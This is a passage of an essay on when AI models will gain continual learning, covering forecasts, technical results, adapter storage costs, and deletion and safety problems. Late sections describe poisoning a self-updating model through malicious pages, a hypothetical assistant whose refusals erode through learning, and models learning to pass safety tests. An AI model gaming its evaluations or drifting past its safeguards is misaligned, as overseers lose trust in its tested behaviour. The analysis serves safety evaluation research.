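Their post also inspired the Manifold question about a GPT-4-level model built on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a rival to the usual design of language models. In mid-October 2025, 84 traders put the probability at 9%. This doesn't directly contradict the 75% forecast, because the question didn't require any memory. It could have counted an HRM with fixed weights, but not a constantly learning model of another design. The 9% mostly reflects traders' doubt that this architecture would catch up with GPT-4 in a few months.

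### A dozen traders

Manifold also has three questions closer to the subject. The one on weight-based online learning by 2028 has rules that resemble the automatic criterion. A companion question, *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2027?*, has an earlier date. The third, *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?*, is much looser. Traders bet on all three with play money called mana.

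| Question | Price | Date of price | Traders | Nearest criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, online learning by 2028 | 57% | 9 May 2026 | 12 | Automatic |
| Manifold, online learning by 2027 | 25% | 25 March 2026 | 3 | Automatic |
| Manifold, breakthrough before 2027 | 40% | 29 October 2025 | 12 | None, since the learning need not last |

The title of the 2027 question implies a deadline at the end of 2026, but its rules give the same deadline as the other question, the end of 2027. If the rules apply, the two questions are identical and at least one price is badly wrong. If the title applies, the two prices together imply a 32% chance that the event happens during 2027. One of the questions has only three traders, so the prices are weak evidence under either reading.

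Even the 57% is unreliable. One trader placed an order for 10,000 mana on NO at 50% and asked for takers. Total trading on the question by May was only about 18,000 mana, so that order alone could have moved the price a long way. The price is best read as the opinion of about a dozen interested people. It's also only a rough guide to the automatic criterion, because the bet requires a top-ten ranking but not lasting memory.

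The breakthrough question is about learning from context while a model is in use. A model that handled long inputs better, or learned from its mistakes during a task, could qualify even if it retained nothing after the session ended. The advance has to be a new idea, not just more scaling, and publicly available models have to use it. The question's creator gives the Titans paper as an example of good results that aren't enough by themselves.

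Only Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* (2025) includes long-term memory. One of its many options, "a significant advance in continual learning", requires a model to remember facts or skills over a long time "like a human". The model also must not make the glaring memory errors that were common among the bots in AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents work on open-ended projects. This option is close to the broad criterion, but it's hard to judge. When someone suggested a benchmark, a trader objected that it didn't specify what score would count as success. The creator plans to settle the options around 1 January 2027.

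### Patel and Sutskever on learning a job

In June 2025, Dwarkesh Patel's median forecast was 2032 for an AI that learns on the job as easily and quickly as a human, for any white-collar work. For example, after six months, such an AI working as his video editor would understand his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would. In a summary quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Patel attributes big companies' slowness to transform their work with language models to the difficulty of getting humanlike labour out of models that lack some basic abilities, rather than to stodgy managers. He considers continual learning a huge bottleneck.

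In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) added that how AI companies spend their money suggests a humanlike learner is not close. A supply chain of firms now builds environments that train models to navigate a web browser or make financial models in Excel. He argued that building in these skills beforehand would be pointless if models could soon learn them at work. *What are we scaling?* (2025), a summary of the essay's audio version, gives his estimate for human-level continual learning as another 5 to 10 years, or roughly 2030 to 2035.

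The spending is weak evidence about anything beyond the next couple of years, because a company that expected a humanlike learner in 2029 would still want to sell a model that can use Excel in 2026. The argument is strongest against people who expect such a learner very soon.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, responded to Patel's June forecast by putting the probability at 50% by the end of 2028. He expects AI to surpass the best human programmers first, and then to speed up research so much that flexible online learning follows in the same year. He therefore disagrees with Patel mostly about how fast research will go. In *AI 2027*, the leading company updates its best model's weights daily by early 2027. That model would be internal, so it could satisfy the first two premises for some time before anyone outside the company could test it.

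*Perspectives on continual learning* also quotes the reply that human learning on the job is fairly similar to what AI companies already do. People notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and reinforcement learning does something similar. Current models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but on this view both are differences of degree that are getting smaller. If that's right, Patel's editor doesn't depend on any single breakthrough, although the gap could still take years to close.

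Patel's date is for a harder task than remembering a text, so a forecast for remembering a text could be earlier. An AI editor that had learned unwritten preferences over six months could almost certainly remember two sentences about the *Maren* and reason with them, but a model could remember every report it read and still be a poor editor.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, sets a similarly high bar. Taylor's collection records his 2025 estimate of "five to twenty" years until AI can learn as well as a human, which means 2030 to 2045. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in Transformer, reports that he agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck. It also quotes a reply from Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, who thinks developers will get something indistinguishable from human learning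 "for free" if they just keep scaling their systems. Sutskever could accept that a scaled-up system might look that way on many tasks and still say it doesn't learn as a person does. Lambert's standard is more useful to someone who only wants to know whether a model will remember a report.

### Amodei and Douglas on an easier problem

Dario Amodei said in the summer of 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". By February 2026 he was also questioning whether AI needed it at all. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that month, he acknowledged that models need trillions of tokens in training, far more than any person reads, but he thinks that once trained, they adapt very well to what is in a long context. He was defending a route to the broad criterion, not predicting when models would update their own weights.

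Mowshowitz wrote in February 2026 that context and skills, meaning written instructions that a model can load when it needs them, would mostly solve continual learning. He expected this to be "plenty good enough", and for that to be clear within the year. His forecast also concerns the broad criterion, and it is weakest for the sort of job Patel worries about, where nobody writes down what an employee needs to know.

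Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, was more definite than Amodei. In December 2025 he said that continual learning would probably get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. The prediction is nearly impossible to judge without a definition of "satisfying". ChatGPT's file memory might count if storing text is enough. If Douglas meant a released product whose weights keep learning, no public evidence had confirmed his prediction by autumn 2026.

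Specialists quoted by Transformer were much more cautious about the weights. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, said that Nested Learning was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". People still had to prepare its data, and nobody had shown it acquiring new skills in real settings. When an investor asked Ali Behrouz whether his results were enough to solve the problem, he said they might be, "but I doubt that". Another researcher, Chris Paxton, pointed out that Hope was small, with at most 1.3 billion weights.

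Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that it would take about a decade to work through the shortcomings of AI agents, including their lack of continual learning. According to Transformer, he has also said that the field is "three or four or five" big papers away from solving continual learning. The two estimates are hard to combine, but both could be true if the papers came slowly or if products lagged well behind them.

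Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more confident about the method. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, he thinks catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. The two have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience. But Sutton also thinks language models represent only about a quarter of intelligence, so his optimism about the method doesn't necessarily mean a self-updating chatbot will appear sooner.

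*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning by updating a model's weights may be closer than most people assume, provided that recent techniques scale. Inc. Russia describes a November 2026 result from Georgia Tech, a method called Synapse. One language model writes artificial news articles, questions and examples of right and wrong answers about new events, and another is trained on them. The researchers tested it on invented elections, disasters and sports results set between 2030 and 2035. Gemma 3 scored 79.07% with Synapse and 53.73% with one of the best alternatives. Synapse's advantage was especially large on questions that linked several events, but the models became worse at exact numbers such as wind speeds.

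Synapse strengthens the case for the weights criterion, since it teaches a model invented facts that the model can combine. Gemma 3 comes in several sizes, and the largest probably exceeds GPT-4. However, the researchers haven't tested Synapse as a way to update a model continuously, so it doesn't solve the problem of forgetting.

The other result is further from meeting the automatic criterion than it sounds. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that a model edited some of its own 27 billion weights. It was given access to those weights, a set of graded practice problems and a workspace for writing code. Its best edit raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves. Each session started from the original weights, so the edits never built on one another, and none stored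 the contents of a text.

### Newman on memories nobody thinks to look for

Steve Newman's Second Thoughts essay *Why We Won't Achieve AGI Until Memory Is A Core Architectural Component*, written when GPT-4 was new, predates most of these forecasts and goes deeper into what memory has to do. Newman imagines a man whose cable box has died and who is planning for a technician's visit the next afternoon. The man remembers that the last technician had trouble parking, so he decides to ask his wife to take the car. Nothing about a broken cable box would have led him to search his memory for parking problems.

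Newman doubted that a vector search would pick out that memory over a similar but useless one, such as the last technician's name. A model asked only for a fleet maintenance plan would have the same problem recalling the *Maren*'s clash with the yard's closure. Newman concluded that long-term memory would have to be part of the network and its training, as attention already was. He thought this was "one or more breakthroughs away" but named no year.

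Some of his objections concerned software that has since improved. The stores he described only grew, so a to-do list would fill up with finished tasks and notes marking them finished. Agents can now edit and delete their notes, and ChatGPT's background process is supposed to revise old ones. His doubts about vector search have held up better, since the best embedding models did badly when Weller and colleagues tested them.

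A report from Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, is the best reply to the main argument. In February 2026 he wrote that when he gave Claude Opus 4.6 a complex project, it would look for similar work on his machine and bring up, for example, a data-processing problem from an unrelated project two months earlier. The model was using information from an old text in new reasoning months later, without Ball asking it to. His account is an anecdote that describes typical behaviour in his own words, but it fits the broad criterion well.

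Ball's example is still easier than Newman's. The old project and the new one used the same software tool, so a search for the tool's name would have found the connection. Newman's cable box and parking space share no such word. A system that reads everything relevant before it starts could perhaps find that kind of link too, but it would have to know which files to read.

Newman raised another difficulty that none of these replies address. Someone writing a novel over two years organises their memory at the start in ways that only become useful at the end. To train a model to do this, a developer needs to know how well its early decisions turned out. SEAL could score a set of study notes in under a minute because the questions followed immediately. If the questions came six months later, a developer would get two rounds of feedback a year. Simulating those months can provide feedback faster,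 but only helps if the simulated months resemble real ones.

The October 2025 essay *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, quoted in *Perspectives on continual learning*, reaches a milder conclusion than Newman. It scores both GPT-4 and GPT-5 at zero for long-term memory storage and says that this gap, unlike the others it lists, needs a breakthrough. But it expects a standard breakthrough, comparable to OpenAI's first reasoning model, rather than a completely new approach to AI.

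### What it would cost to let every user's model learn

Suppose a method does work at GPT-4's level. A developer who wants to sell it could give each user a set of adapters and leave the main weights alone. For a model with 80 layers and four adapters in each, of the size used earlier for a single matrix, one user's storage would be

80 × 4 × 262,144 weights × 2 bytes ≈ 168 MB

One user's adapters would take 168 megabytes, about the size of a short phone video. A million users' adapters would take 168 terabytes, a normal amount of data for a large internet company. A drive that reads five gigabytes a second could load one user's adapters in about 0.03 seconds.

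Adapters also make the model more efficient to run. A chip can normally serve many users at once efficiently because they all use the same weights. With adapters, users still share the large matrices, and each needs only a small correction. Adapters for a hundred simultaneous users would add about 17 gigabytes, while a hundred complete copies of a model with 70 billion weights would take up 14,000 gigabytes.

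Studying could cost far more than storage. EntiGraph turned each source token into about 350 tokens of training text. At that rate, a model would need 10.5 million tokens of study material a day for a user who reads 30,000 tokens a day. For a million users, the daily total would be 10.5 trillion tokens, within the range Krishnamurthy gives for the entire training text of a large model. Shorter study notes, like the lists of implications in SEAL, would greatly reduce this total, but a developer would have to show that they still work for long documents and for a stream of them.

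A user's adapters would become useless whenever the company replaced the underlying model. Fable 5's successor came only 12 weeks after it, and at that pace the model would change twice during a six-month test. Mowshowitz pointed out in February 2026 that anyone who puts new learning into the weights has to start again every few months or stay one model behind.

A company could keep the user's documents and train new adapters on them for each new model. But those adapters wouldn't build on the old ones, so the system would stop meeting the automatic criterion each time. Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes about AI, wrote that month that companies may not gain much from true continual learning over learning from context while they keep releasing smarter models every few months.

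### Deletion and poisoned text

Per-user adapters would also help with privacy. If a company trained one shared set of weights on every user's documents, a confidential ferry report could appear in an answer to a competitor. With separate adapters, the report would affect only answers to people using the account that uploaded it.

Deleting the report would still be difficult. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that the owner of a retrieved document can delete it if it causes harm, but removing something harmful that a model has learned in its weights requires altering the right weights, and nobody knows how to do this reliably.

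A developer could get round the problem by saving a copy of the adapters every day. To remove a report that the user uploaded in March, the software would load the copy from the day before the upload and retrain it on everything else the user had read since. Six months of daily copies would need about 31 gigabytes per user. The company would also have to keep all the user's other text, even though the purpose of removing the report is to protect the user's privacy.

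A model that learns from its users can also learn from people who want to damage it. Transformer notes that if a chatbot updated its weights after every piece of feedback, bad actors could easily teach it to be racist. Giving each user a separate adapter limits the damage to one account, but it doesn't protect a user whose own model reads a malicious web page. Someone could find a planted instruction by reading a notes file, but a habit planted in an adapter might show up only in the model's behaviour.

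Everyone who answered the relevant part of the *Perspectives on continual learning* survey expected continual learning to give attackers more ways to retrain a model against its developer's wishes. One respondent thought this was why AI companies hadn't introduced continual learning, since a company doesn't know what users will write and so can't control how the model will behave. Another suggested filtering the text before the model learns from it.

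### Safety tests on a model that has changed

Before a release, developers and some government institutes test whether a model will help with dangerous requests. The results apply to the model that users get because its weights don't change between testing and release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative piece describes a hypothetical coding assistant called CodeBot that passes these tests and then keeps learning from its users. Six months later, the model has changed so much that the report on it is no longer accurate.

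This can happen without anyone attacking CodeBot. When it refuses a request, users sometimes object that they are security professionals, and many of them are. If the model learns from what satisfies people, it learns that those who object usually have a good reason, and it gradually refuses less. It may also become better at exploiting software flaws because security researchers discuss their work with it. Its trained tendency to refuse is stored in weights that later learning can overwrite, just as it can overwrite a fact about the Tolvik yard.

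Yejin Choi, a computer scientist, made the same point at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Machine learning students are taught to keep training and testing separate, and she warned that earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore" for models that keep learning. If each user had a separate adapter, a company with a million users would be running a million slightly different models, and its safety team would have tested only the shared starting model.

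The Oxford piece suggests several remedies, none of them mature. A regulator could require a new test whenever a model's weights have moved more than a set distance from the version that passed. But limiting how far the weights can move also limits how much the model can learn. Developers could instead freeze the parts of the model responsible for safety and let only the other parts learn. Adapters leave the main weights frozen, but they change the calculation for every token, so refusal behavior stored in those weights could still stop working.

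If researchers knew which internal features made the model refuse, they could also check after every update that those features were still there, which would be much quicker than trying thousands of prompts. But current methods for finding such features assume that the model doesn't change. Under constant testing with prompts, a model that learns from its tests may learn to pass them. Testing a throwaway copy would avoid this, if the developer supplies one.

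A developer may decide that this is too much trouble. Amodei suggested in February 2026 that preventing AI systems from learning continually might be one way to keep them safe. The researchers behind the self-editing model want a person to approve every new version that a model makes of itself. If each update had to wait for approval, the system wouldn't meet the automatic criterion even if everything else worked. Gabe Goodhart, who heads IBM's work on open AI architecture, gave IBM's website another reason for caution: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." That consistency is hard to guarantee when a model behaves differently for each user.

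Strong commercial pressure pushes in the other direction. The training data of a coding assistant trained in January doesn't cover a software library released in March, and the assistant can repeat a mistake after its user has corrected it many times. Engram, whose slogan is that its models are "always training", is betting that companies will pay to fix this. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Engram co-founder Jessy Lin argues that models are now limited mainly by how well they understand new and changing situations, not by raw intelligence.

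Businesses are probably the easiest customers to start with. A developer would need only one set of weights per firm, each firm could decide what its model reads, and a contract could specify who is responsible for deleting data. A self-updating model may therefore reach businesses well before the general public. Such a release would satisfy the criterion, but an independent test would be harder to arrange.

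### Who would wait six months?

Even after its release, such a model might go a long time without a proper test. Nobody seems to have published one for ChatGPT's file memory, although it would only require uploading a text, waiting six months and asking a list of questions. Part of the reason is probably that the results would be out of date, since OpenAI would have changed both the model and the memory software during the wait, and few customers would care how the old combination had performed.

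The weights and automatic criteria add a technical obstacle, because a closed-book test needs every store and search tool switched off. Outsiders can't check this on a commercial service, since a hidden notes file and a trained adapter can produce the same reply. The test would be much easier if a developer released both its weights and its updating software, because a university group could then run it without the developer's help. If a company offers such a model only through its own service, the first good evidence may have to come from that company.
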